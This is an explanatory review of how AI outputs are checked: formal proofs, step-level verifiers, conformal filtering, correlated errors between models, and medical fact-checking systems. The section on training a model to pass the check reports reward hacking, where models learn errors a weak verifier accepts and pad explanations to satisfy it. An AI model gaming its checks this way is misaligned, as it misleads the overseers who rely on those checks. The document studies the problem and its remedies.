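
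#### A proved theorem and an unchecked paper

Some statements are longer than this. According to Xena, the Lean statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a vast theorem in algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions written by AI, and nobody is known to have carefully checked them all. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the theorem has a proof, since most errors in the definitions would probably have made the theorem false.

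A Lean proof may also cover less than the paper it accompanies. Of 290 papers that OpenAI released with Lean code, about 38 came with code that does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who knew only that a paper had Lean code could easily assume that the code covered the main theorem.

Even when the theorem in Lean matches the written one, the written proof may contain errors. An AI model that translates the proof into Lean can replace a faulty step with one that works. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION* that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, because the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. If so, the Lean proof still establishes its own theorem, but it does not show that the written proof is correct. Validity and faithfulness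 differ in a similar way, since a correct argument for a conclusion may not be the argument that somebody gave.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This rules out a translator that is always right, but it does not show how often good translators fail on ordinary papers.

### Checking steps without translating them

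Most explanations have no formal version, so developers also train models to judge reasoning as written. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, whereas an outcome check looks only at the final answer. *Let's Verify Step by Step* released PRM800K, a large set of labeled steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits that paper with showing that step-level training can improve mathematical reasoning.

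Suppose a model reasons as follows about a patient who is 82 and weighs 58 kg:

1. The patient is over 80.
2. The label lowers the dose for anyone who meets one condition.
3. Therefore the dose is 2.5 mg.

An outcome check would pass the answer because the dose is right, but a step-level verifier should flag step 2. Step 3 follows from the earlier steps, so the model can repair the argument only if the verifier identifies the first error.

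ProcessBench, a common test, measures this on solutions to mathematics problems from school to olympiad level. A verifier must identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) explains that the score is an F1 calculated from two accuracies instead of precision and recall: the share of flawed solutions in which the verifier identifies the right step, and the share of correct solutions that it accepts. A verifier with 50% on flawed solutions and 90% on correct ones scores 64%, and a verifier that accepts every solution scores zero.

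Scores on ProcessBench do not carry over well to harder mathematics. *Hard2Verify* (2025) used 200 proofs that leading AI models had written for olympiad-level problems, and people spent over 500 hours labeling the steps. A step had to be both correct and sufficiently supported to pass, which brings Hard2Verify closer to testing validity. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Current models may do considerably better, since the 29 verifiers compared were from 2025 or earlier. However, *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (September 2026) still describes finding the first error as difficult even for strong verifiers.

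Progress depends partly on labels for individual steps, which are expensive. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) improved on a standard process reward model by 9.2% in the same training setup. The older Qwen verifier, which was trained on far more labeled steps, still had the best overall score on ProcessBench. A verifier trained on automatically guessed labels did very badly. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports more success without human labels, by training a verifier on a language model's own judgments of each step.

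*The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) distinguishes three ways a step-level verifier can fail. It may accept a flawed solution, reject a correct one, or detect an error but flag the wrong step. The third failure matters most when software sends the flagged step back for repair, because the model may then change a correct step and leave the error in place.

Even a perfect step-level verifier would not show whether the model used the steps to reach its answer. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore adds a separate test of whether changes to pivotal steps carry through to the answer. Step-level verifiers can also be used to reward a model during training, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that badly specified rewards for individual steps are easier to exploit than rewards for final answers.

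## What passing a check tells you

Every verifier described so far misses some errors, so a claim that passes may still be wrong. The share of passing claims that are wrong depends on the verifier's sensitivity and specificity, and on the share of all checked claims that are wrong.

### From a pass to a probability

Suppose an AI system's answers about cancer cases contain 10,000 claims, of which 6% are wrong. A verifier with a sensitivity of 46% and a specificity of 99% checks them all. These are rounded figures from Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering*, who checked a model's answers about 40 patients. The verdicts come out like this:

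| | Passed | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 324 | 276 | 600 |
| Right claims | 9,306 | 94 | 9,400 |
| All claims | 9,630 | 370 | 10,000 |

Of the 9,630 claims that pass, 324 are wrong, or 3.4%. Bayes' rule gives the same result without the table:

P(wrong | pass) = P(wrong) × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ [P(wrong) × (1 − sensitivity) + P(right) × specificity]

= 0.06 × 0.54 ÷ (0.06 × 0.54 + 0.94 × 0.99) ≈ 0.034

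A pass lowers the chance that a claim is wrong only from 6% to 3.4%, because the verifier passes more than half of the wrong claims. A flag is much more informative, since about three quarters of flagged claims are wrong.

The error rate among claims that pass depends heavily on how many claims were wrong before checking. With the same verifier, if 20% of the claims were wrong, 12% of those that passed would still be wrong. If only 1% were wrong, about 0.5% of those that passed would be. A low error rate among passed claims may therefore be due more to the writer's accuracy than to the verifier's.

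A reader usually relies on a whole answer, and the answers in the cancer study contained an average of 13 claims. If all 13 pass and errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is

1 − (1 − 0.034)¹³ ≈ 0.36

Without any check it would be 55%.

One misread laboratory value can make several claims wrong, so errors in the same answer are often not independent. Suppose wrong claims always come in groups of three. For 6% of all claims to be wrong, 26% of answers must contain one group. If the verifier judges each claim independently, it will rarely miss all three errors, and only about 5% of the answers that pass in full will contain errors. If it always catches or misses the whole group, the figure is 16%. Both figures are well below the 36% for independent errors, but each faulty answer now contains three errors instead of one or two.

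### Deleting doubtful claims

A hospital might prefer to choose an acceptable error rate in advance. Conformal factuality, a method from Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, makes this possible by deleting the claims most likely to be wrong:

1. Collect a set of questions and the model's answers, split the answers into claims, and have people label each claim right or wrong. This is the calibration set.
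2. Give every claim a score for how likely it is to be right, such as an entailment model's probability of support.
3. For each calibration answer, find the highest score of any wrong claim. Deleting every claim up to that score would leave only right ones.
4. Sort these n scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score in position k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable error rate.
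5. In each new answer, delete every claim that does not score above the threshold.

With 30 calibration answers and a target of 90%, k is 28, so the threshold is the third-highest of the 30 scores. The method then guarantees that

1 − α ≤ P(every remaining claim is right) ≤ 1 − α + 1 ÷ (n + 1)

To see why, imagine adding the new answer's highest wrong score to the sorted list. If the new question is like the calibration questions, this score is equally likely to land in any of the n + 1 positions. The chance that it lands in position k or lower is k ÷ (n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. In those cases, the threshold removes every wrong claim.

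The guarantee holds however bad the scores are, but with worse scores the filter has to delete more correct claims. In the apixaban example, it might keep the patient's age and weight and the label's rule but delete the dose. The remaining claims would all be correct, but the doctor still wouldn't know what dose to prescribe.

The main assumption is that new questions and calibration questions are exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no statistical difference. This assumption fails if a hospital calibrates the filter on questions about prostate cancer and then uses it for questions about anticoagulants. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) reports that current versions of the method are not robust to changes in the data or distracting passages in the input. The guarantee also holds only on average across questions, so a filter with a 90% target could be right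 99% of the time on easy questions and much less often on hard ones.

#### Results for multi-step retrieval

In Mohri and Hashimoto's first results with GPT-4, the share of fully correct answers rose from 30% to 80% on biographies and from 75% to 95% on mathematics problems, and most of the claims remained in the answers.

Filtering has removed a larger share of claims in multi-step retrieval, where a model uses what it finds in one search to write the next query. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested two models on 60 questions from each of three datasets. Without filtering, 56% to 76% of answers were fully supported. Filtering with a target of 95% raised this to 96% or 97% but kept only 4% to 31% of the claims.

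Many answers lost all their claims, and an empty answer counts as fully supported because it contains nothing wrong. The results for GPT-4o-mini on two of the datasets show how much this matters:

| Target | Natural Questions: answers with any claims left | Share of those fully supported | TriviaQA: answers with any claims left | Share of those fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 65% | 70% | 93% | 81% |
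| 90% | 32% | 74% | 78% | 90% |
| 95% | 10% | 72% | 48% | 95% |

On TriviaQA, a stricter target made the remaining answers more reliable. On Natural Questions, it left most answers empty and barely improved the reliability of the rest. There, 72% of the non-empty answers were fully supported, despite the 95% target.

Part of the problem may be the score, which multiplies a passage's similarity to the question by its similarity to the claim. "The dose is 5 mg" and "the dose is 2.5 mg" would probably get nearly the same score. The calibration sets were also small. With 30 answers and a target of 95%, the threshold is the highest of the 30 scores, so one confident error can make the filter delete most of the claims in every new answer.

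In Rehman and Yeh's later study, *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026), the model decides when to search again. With GPT-6 Luna and a target of 95%, between 17% and 51% of answers kept at least one claim, depending on the dataset, and 89% to 96% of those were fully supported. On Natural Questions, the filter raised the share of fully supported answers from 65% to 89% among those that kept a claim, but it removed every claim from the other 83% of answers.

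An alternative to deleting claims is to steer the model towards high-scoring answers as it writes, as in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026). This method stayed close to the chosen target and produced more useful answers than deletion, especially when the claims in an answer depended on one another.

In both of Rehman and Yeh's studies, the model that wrote the answers also labeled the claims for calibration. The guarantee therefore covers claims that model would label as supported, which may include its own mistakes.

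### When writer and verifier make the same mistakes

Suppose a second verifier, with the same sensitivity and specificity as the first, also passes a claim about a cancer case. If the two verifiers' mistakes are independent, the chance that the claim is wrong falls from 3.4% to 1.9%. If the second verifier always gives the same verdict as the first, the chance stays at 3.4%.

The same problem can arise between the model that writes an answer and the one that checks it. If both have learned that anyone over 80 should get the lower dose of apixaban, the first will make the mistake and the second will pass it. In the cancer study, GPT-4o did both jobs, so the sensitivity of 46% reflects any mistakes the two roles share. A sensitivity measured on another model's errors could be misleadingly high.

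Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express the overlap between two models as

share of false claims both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁)] × √[p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%. If their mistakes are independent, 0.5% of false claims pass both models. If the first model makes every mistake the second one makes, 5% pass both, which is ten times as many. With a correlation of 0.25, 2.1% pass both.

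A correlation of 0.25 is realistic. Gorbett and colleagues found this average correlation between the yes-or-no verdicts of 15 open models, after adjusting for the models' tendency to answer yes. On average, two models both accepted 13.3% of false claims, compared with the 9.3% expected if their mistakes had been independent.

Choosing a verifier from a different model family helped little. The researchers compared families using probes, simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose slightly. Across individual pairs, it ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a verifier's accuracy probably matters more than which company made it.

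One way to find shared mistakes without knowing the right answers is to give both models a claim and its opposite, such as "this patient qualifies for the lower dose" and "this patient does not qualify for the lower dose". If both models accept both statements, they must share a mistake. With the same adjustment for yes-answers, this test caught 30% to 78% of shared mistakes, depending on the dataset. It cannot catch a shared mistake when both models accept the false statement and reject the true one.

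#### Nine judges, about two votes

Adding more judges does not solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence supported another, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 pairs of sentences had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct. Kohli estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

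effective votes = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × φ]

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors, which was 0.391. Nine judges were therefore equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

The majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Unanimity was therefore useful evidence, but its accuracy was well below the 99.99% that Kohli calculated for independent judges.

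The test deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "mistakes" may be reasonable readings. But differences in difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

Models also tend to make the same errors on multiple-choice tests. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, but being from the same company raised agreement by only about two percentage points. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one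 model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting did not reliably pick out the correct answer.

A verifier that works differently from the writer is less likely to make the same mistakes. For example, a program that calculates the apixaban dose from age, weight and creatinine will not repeat a language model's mistake in applying the dosing rule. But the program could still share a misreading of the label if a language model translated the rule into code.

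### Training a model to pass the check

A verifier's sensitivity can fall after someone has measured it. If developers reward a model for passing a check, the model may learn to make errors that the verifier misses. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) calls these "accepted errors". Training rewards them just as it rewards right answers, so the average reward can rise while accuracy falls. If this cut the sensitivity in the cancer example from 46% to 10%, and 6% of all claims were still wrong, 5.5% of the passed claims would be wrong, so the check would be almost worthless.

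Something similar can happen without training if software keeps rewriting a claim until it passes. If a claim stays wrong through three versions and the verifier has an independent 46% chance of catching each one, the chance that at least one version passes is 90%.

#### An experiment in medicine and science

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer open-ended questions in medicine and science. Each question had a rubric, a list of criteria such as facts that a good answer should mention. A verifier checked which criteria each answer met, and the model's reward depended on the results. A separate panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers, but its grades did not affect training.

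At regular intervals, the researchers looked at the criteria that the verifier had just begun to count as met. They then calculated the share that all three panel members rejected:

| Verifier used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weaker) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (stronger) | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

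With the weaker verifier, most of the apparent progress late in training was false. Scores on HealthBench, a separate medical test, peaked at step 200, and the model had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Nothing in the verifier's own scores indicated that training should stop.

In about a third of the wrongly credited cases, a criterion had several required parts and the verifier accepted an answer that was missing one. Similarly, an apixaban answer that mentions age but not weight could get credit for explaining the "two of three conditions" rule. In about a fifth of the cases, the answer was on the right topic but didn't meet the criterion.

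The panel consists of language models too, so it may share some of the verifier's mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained only once in each setting, but the medical result was similar with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

Problems remained even with a stronger verifier. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of medical questions, but without the rubric, the same judges preferred the original model's answers on 78%. The trained model's answers were more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight was for including something, and only about 9% was for avoiding errors or other faults.

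#### Learning to list every reason

Explanations have the same weakness. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues trained a small model to explain why a security policy had allowed or blocked a request. Each request had ten features, such as the user's role. The policies were simple enough for a program to calculate exactly which features had determined each decision, so the researchers always knew how good each explanation really was.

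One verifier rewarded explanations whose stated reasons were enough to settle the decision. This tests validity, and an explanation can pass by listing nearly every feature. The model learned to do this, in one case citing eight features when three had settled the decision. After training, the verifier's average score was 0.94, but the true score had fallen from 0.73 to 0.67. Training with the exact score as the reward raised the true score to 0.87.

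True scores were also lower than with exact rewards in all ten repeat runs with other training setups, although the loss was smaller and not always statistically significant. The experiment tested only small models and simple policies. But in the Gemini-related training run described earlier, which Google reported in October 2026, a penalty that also applied to written reasoning likewise made that reasoning a worse guide to the model's behaviour.

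#### Proposed remedies

The simplest remedy is a stronger verifier, which greatly reduced false progress in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment. They also propose a way to tell when to stop training. The model writes answers with the rubric in its input, and the researchers measure how much less probable those answers become without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked, so developers could use it instead of a panel. Mahmoud and colleagues also suggest adding error penalties to the rubric but have not tested this.

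Arunkumar and colleagues recommend testing a verifier before training with it, by counting how often it ranks the worse explanation higher in pairs of known quality. The verifier that rewarded long lists ranked the worse explanation higher 21% of the time. One that scored only the final decision did no better than chance. In a separate test, a language-model judge ranked the worse explanation higher 9% of the time, and a single training run with that judge worked about as well as training with exact scores.

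They also recommend penalising irrelevant reasons and, if some error is unavoidable, choosing a verifier that is too strict over one that is too lenient. A strict verifier rejects some good answers, but a lenient one can reward the model for getting worse. Either way, developers need to measure the verifier's sensitivity again on the trained model's own errors, because the old figure was measured before the model had learned to pass the check.

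## Checking AI output in medicine

A hospital might use software to check several kinds of AI output. A chatbot's advice on treating atrial fibrillation has to agree with guidelines and research. An AI-written note about a patient's stay has to agree with the patient's record. A risk model's explanation of why a patient is likely to develop dementia has to match how the model behaves. A verifier that does well on one of these tasks may do badly on another, and some answers, such as an apixaban dose, need more than one kind of check.

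### Checking advice against guidelines

The cancer figures in the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule come from a system that Vladika and colleagues built to check medical answers against treatment guidelines. It uses GPT-4o throughout and works in five steps:

1. Retrieve seven passages from the guidelines and answer the question from them.
2. Split the answer into claims.
3. Retrieve seven new passages for each claim and judge the claim true or false. The question itself also counts as evidence, so that the verifier doesn't reject a patient's age because no guideline mentions it.
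4. Rewrite the false claims and check them again, up to three times.
5. Rewrite the whole answer with the corrected claims.

Medically trained evaluators then judged the results for 215 questions. These included 40 real cases from a tumour board, a meeting where specialists from several fields agree on a cancer patient's treatment.

| | Prostate cancer, used to design the system | Prostate and breast cancer | Tumour board | Neurology |
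|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 50 | 60 | 40 | 65 |
| Wrong claims flagged (sensitivity) | 78% | 47% | 46% | 52% |
| Right claims passed (specificity) | 96% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Hallucinations caught | 50% | 38% | 25% | 0% |
| Answers improved | 20% | 10% | 50% | 8% |
| Answers made worse | 8% | 0% | 7.5% | 3% |

The researchers measured the 78% sensitivity on the same questions they used to choose the model's instructions. On the other three question sets, the system missed about half of the wrong claims.

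The system still improved 20 of the 40 tumour-board answers and made only three worse. An answer can improve even if the system corrects one error and misses another, and these long answers about complicated cases had more to correct. However, one scientist judged the tumour-board answers, under a colleague's supervision, whereas four blinded physicians judged the second set.

Only about 1% of the 519 claims in the tumour-board answers were hallucinations, so a detection rate of 25% probably means that the system caught one of four. In their abstract, Vladika and colleagues report "an 80% hallucination detection rate". The only matching figure in their main results comes from a different model, MedGemma 27B, on the 50 questions used to design the system. The abstract's other main figure, a 50% improvement in answers, comes from GPT-4o on the tumour-board cases, though a reader could easily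 assume that one system achieved both.

Vladika and colleagues also compared their method with a simpler one, in which a model criticises its own answer and revises it without checking individual claims. On a test of how well answers follow medical guidelines, self-criticism raised GPT-4o's score by 2.9 points and claim checking raised it by 1.1. For three Gemini models, the two methods did about equally well. Claim checking was clearly better for a very small model, Llama 3.2 3B, raising its score by 4.4 points, compared with 0.8 for self-criticism. Unlike self-criticism, claim checking also links each claim to a guideline passage, but it uses about ten times as much text as writing the answer alone.

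#### Auditing the verifier's flags

A follow-up study suggests that a verifier's flags can be much less reliable than the tumour-board results imply. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026), GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions from memory, and a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, checked the answers against four European heart guidelines, including one on atrial fibrillation. The researchers then examined all 606 claims the verifier rejected on its first pass, and a physician confirmed the ones that seemed to be real hallucinations.

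Of the 606 claims the verifier flagged, 284 were hallucinations. In 235 cases, the verifier had made a mistake. The other 87 claims differed from the guideline because they reflected another source or edition. Counting every flag as an error would therefore have overstated the number of hallucinations about twofold. On the tumour-board cases, 85% of flags were correct. The smaller verifier may explain part of the difference, as may the heart guidelines' many numerical thresholds and graded recommendations.

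A single run caught 36% to 41% of the hallucinations, while three runs together caught 71% to 80%. Repeating a check may therefore be worthwhile, but the answers can also vary between runs, which could explain some of the difference.

After the corrections, the verifier still rejected 76 claims in the final answers, 27 of which were correct. Of the other 49, 17 were errors that the system had added while trying to fix something else. From a blind review of 100 accepted claims, Masimov and colleagues estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, with a plausible range of 0.7% to 6.7%.

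#### Advice that contradicts itself

Checking claims one by one can miss problems in how they fit together. *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt* (Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn, 2026) describes a fictional 23-year-old patient who takes isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, and thinks she may be pregnant. GPT-4o's answer first included advice to stop the drug after a positive pregnancy test, but ended with advice to stop it immediately.

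GPT-4o checked this answer and rated all 13 claims it found as true. It missed the contradiction even when the researchers told it to look for inconsistencies. Three pharmacists thought the patient should stop taking the drug at once, without waiting for a test. Yet GPT-4o agreed with the pharmacists on each of 20 separate claims, such as one about whether sumatriptan treats dizziness. It had trouble with advice in which timing mattered, and a patient who read only the first part of the answer could have kept taking the drug for days.

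### Right conclusions without evidence

When AI models answer medical questions, they often cite sources that do not fully support their answers. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 800 medical questions in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*. They used a system called SourceCheckup to compare statements with their cited sources, covering about 58,000 pairs. Depending on the model, the sources did not fully support 50% to 90% of responses. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. These models are now old, but Onweller and colleagues found similar problems in newer models' research reports.

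A source may support a claim but not suit the patient. *When fluency outpaces provenance* treats suitability as a separate question, which depends on factors such as the study's design, how old it is and who took part. For example, a trial in adults may support a claim about a drug's dose but be a poor guide to treating a child.

The opposite problem is a correct conclusion without a supporting passage. Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026) studied this at the US National Library of Medicine in *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*. They had three OpenAI models assess 97 clinical trials for risk of bias, the risk that flaws in a trial's design, conduct or reporting had distorted its results. Reviewers for Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, had already assessed the same trials.

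Each model answered standard questions, such as how the researchers had assigned patients to treatments, and explained its answers. For each answer, a keyword search then found five passages in the trial report, and GPT-5 judged whether they supported the answer.

When the risk categories were reduced to two, GPT-5's overall conclusions always matched those of the Cochrane reviewers. But the judge found support in the trial reports for only about 63% of these conclusions. Across all the questions, average support was 60% to 65% for the three models. In their abstract, Liang and colleagues give the models' accuracy as 90% to 98% across the types of bias, but their detailed results show accuracy of 78% to 83% on missing data and on how the trials measured outcomes.

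A third of the models' answers lacked support, but the models didn't necessarily invent them. Support rose when the judge received five passages instead of one, so some of the missing evidence was probably elsewhere in the report. A correct assessment can also depend on what a report leaves out. If the researchers never described how they assigned patients, no passage will mention the omission.

A reviewer who has to defend an assessment needs the evidence, so even a correct answer means more work if it comes without a supporting passage. Reducing GPT-5's reasoning before it answered lowered its accuracy from 90% to 78% and the share of supported answers from 66% to 56%.

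### Checking notes against a patient's record

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks statements about a patient, such as a weight of 58 kg, against the patient's electronic record, since no guideline can confirm them. The system splits both the new text and the record into short statements. For each statement in the text, it retrieves up to 50 facts from the record, along with their dates and the type of note they came from. A language model then labels the statement as supported, not supported or not addressed.

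In one case, an AI-written summary stated that a patient needed a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock, a dangerous reaction to infection. The patient had both septic shock and a breathing tube, but the nurses' notes recorded that doctors had inserted the tube for a procedure. VeriFact flagged the statement, which was wrong only about why the patient needed the tube.

To test VeriFact, 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours labeling 13,290 statements about 100 hospital patients, with three clinicians judging each statement. Some statements came from summaries by doctors and others from summaries by Llama 3.1 70B, which VeriFact also used as its judge.

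Two clinicians gave the same label to 88.5% of claims from the AI-written summaries. VeriFact matched the clinicians' consensus on 88.8% of these claims, and on 92.7% when it judged whole sentences. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that VeriFact's best result in the published version of the study was 93.2%.

Chung and colleagues conclude that VeriFact probably exceeds the average clinician at this task. But their comparison puts clinicians at a disadvantage, because it measures VeriFact's agreement with a consensus and clinicians' agreement with each other. If there were only two labels and each clinician independently matched the consensus 94% of the time, two clinicians would agree with each other only about 89% of the time, because either could be wrong. By this estimate, VeriFact did somewhat worse than a typical clinician on single claims and about as well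 on whole sentences.

#### Clinicians disagree about errors

Overall agreement is high mainly because most statements are clearly supported. When at least one clinician chose "not supported", agreement fell to between 31% and 34%. This is about what one would expect if usually only one of the three clinicians objected, since only one of the three possible pairs would then agree.

It is hard to measure how many errors a verifier catches because clinicians often disagree about what counts as an error. *CliniCIRCA* (2026) reports a similar pattern for timelines of psychiatric patients' care. Agreement between an AI evaluator and clinicians was 0.99 for correct events but 0.67 for the rare errors, where 1 is perfect agreement.

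#### When the record is wrong or incomplete

VeriFact treats everything in the record as true, so an outdated body weight could cause it to make a mistake. Chung and colleagues note that doctors sometimes copy outdated information into new notes, and that an error can remain in old notes after someone has corrected it elsewhere.

Incomplete records cause false alarms. The doctors who wrote the hospital summaries had talked to patients and seen notes from other departments that were missing from the test data. Even with the two negative labels combined, VeriFact matched the consensus on only 79% of claims from these summaries. Its accuracy could therefore fall when a doctor improves an AI's draft by adding something the patient has just said. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) warns that a statement with no support in the supplied records may be a reasonable inference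 or appear in a document the verifier did not have.

### What a note leaves out

A verifier that starts from the statements in a note can't detect what the note leaves out. If a discharge summary never mentions that the patient takes ketoconazole, every statement in it may be correct and the next doctor may still prescribe the wrong dose of apixaban.

*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* describes a way to check AI-written summaries for omissions. Clinicians list the most important facts about a case, and several language models vote on whether a summary includes each one. The models' votes agreed closely with the majority view of seven physicians, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single expert. The method depends on clinicians choosing the right facts, and writing a list for every patient would take some of the time the summaries are supposed to save.

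#### How strict instructions change the error rate

Fox and colleagues looked for omissions and false statements in notes written by AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the clinician's note. They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial products, which produced 565 notes. One language model searched the notes for possible errors. Two models from different companies then compared each important possible error with the transcript and rejected it if the note was reasonably defensible. A third model decided when the two disagreed.

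Of 5,898 candidate errors, 618 remained, and 31% of the notes contained at least one of these. They included wrong or missing information about allergies and medicines. Two of the products also recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations, where none could have taken place.

The researchers then gave one of the models the same evidence but more lenient instructions for confirming an error, and the share of candidate errors it confirmed rose from 9% to 79%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the notes in this sample contained an error. If a hospital compares two scribes using their makers' own error rates, any difference may therefore reflect the makers' standards more than the scribes' accuracy.

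The strict standard produced few false alarms. A physician among the authors upheld 20 of 21 confirmed errors in a blind review, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in another sample. But the physician also judged all nine rejected candidates in the blind review to be real errors. This suggests that the 31% figure is too low by at least one doctor's standards, but it doesn't show how many real errors the strict standard missed overall, because the nine came from candidates that the models had rated important.

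### Checking the explanation of a patient's risk

An explanation of a risk score can be wrong about what affected the score even if everything it says about the patient is true. Evaluators in *Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns* compared explanations of a risk model's predictions with patients' records. If an explanation mentioned a heart rate of 120 beats per minute, they looked for that value in the patient's measurements. This check can catch an invented heart rate, but it can't show whether the heart rate affected the prediction.

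Kamalov's dementia study, described earlier, also checked the reports' statements about missing tests by restoring hidden test results. A test counted as making a difference if its result changed the predicted risk by at least 10 percentage points.

Adding back a brain scan for amyloid, a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease, changed the prediction in 26% to 43% of cases, depending on how the model handled missing data. Adding back a genetic test changed it in only 3% to 10%. The openly available language models that wrote the reports exaggerated the value of missing tests. In 71% of their statements about these tests, they wrote that the test would change the prediction, but only 26% of the tests did. A patient could undergo an unnecessary lumbar puncture if a doctor followed such advice.

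Claude Sonnet 5.5 was more likely than the open models to wrongly predict that a test would make no difference. When the result did change the model's prediction, this error had occurred in 5% to 26% of cases, depending on the test, compared with 2% to 10% for the open models.

The verifier corrected many of these statements, but it did so by checking each one against the restored result, which a clinic would not have for a patient who has not had the scan. Software could instead try a range of plausible results and report how often the prediction would change, but that would only be an estimate. The ground truth also covers only the model's prediction, and a test that barely changes the predicted risk may still be useful to the doctor for another reason.

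The verifier missed most direction errors, which are false statements about whether a finding raised or lowered the predicted risk, mainly because it failed to detect statements about direction. In a sample of reports, it identified 120 statements about the direction or relative importance of findings, while a language-model judge found 8,615 about direction alone. The share of the open models' reports with at least one direction error fell from 57% with no special instructions to 42% with verification. It fell because the verified reports were shorter and contained fewer statements about direction, not because the statements were more accurate. Claude made almost no direction errors with or without the verifier.

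The open models sometimes reported a missing test when none was missing, most often when told to name missing tests. A fixed template with a field for missing tests, which the model could fill with "none", eliminated this error and takes less work than another round of checking.

### When clinicians must be able to review the reasons

US law gives some developers a reason to make their software's recommendations easy to check. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, the FDA does not regulate certain decision-support software as a medical device. To qualify, the software must support health professionals, not patients, and must not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic devices. It must also let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software when they diagnose or treat a patient.

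An automated check could speed up the review of the apixaban dose by showing each claim next to the passage that supports it, adding the date of the recorded weight, and pointing out anything missing from the record.

The links from claims to guideline passages would have to be correct. When Vladika and colleagues had GPT-4o find the best guideline passage for each claim, its first choice was correct 75% of the time, and the correct passage was among its first three choices 92% of the time. Showing three passages would therefore help, but readers would have more to read. Vladika and colleagues also note that medical chatbots with retrieval may count as medical devices under European law, where tracing an answer to its sources is part of showing that a product is trustworthy.

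A "verified" label helps much less with independent review, because a pharmacist who accepts a dose based on the label is relying on two programs instead of one: the program that suggested the dose and the program that checked it.

A pharmacist can work out the apixaban dose without the model, but no published rule converts a set of scans and blood tests into a 62% risk of dementia. The doctor has to rely on an account of how the model weighed the results, and has little else to review if that account is wrong. As Bolla and colleagues' exam-question study illustrates, a plausible list of findings may not be what produced the answer.

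A hospital might want to phase out human review, with a doctor approving every recommendation at first and only a sample later. Early results with no errors are weaker evidence of accuracy than they seem. If the doctor reviews 100 recommendations and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be about 3%, since a system with that rate would have a 5% chance of making no errors in 100 recommendations. If the doctor notices only half of the errors, the true rate could be about 6%.

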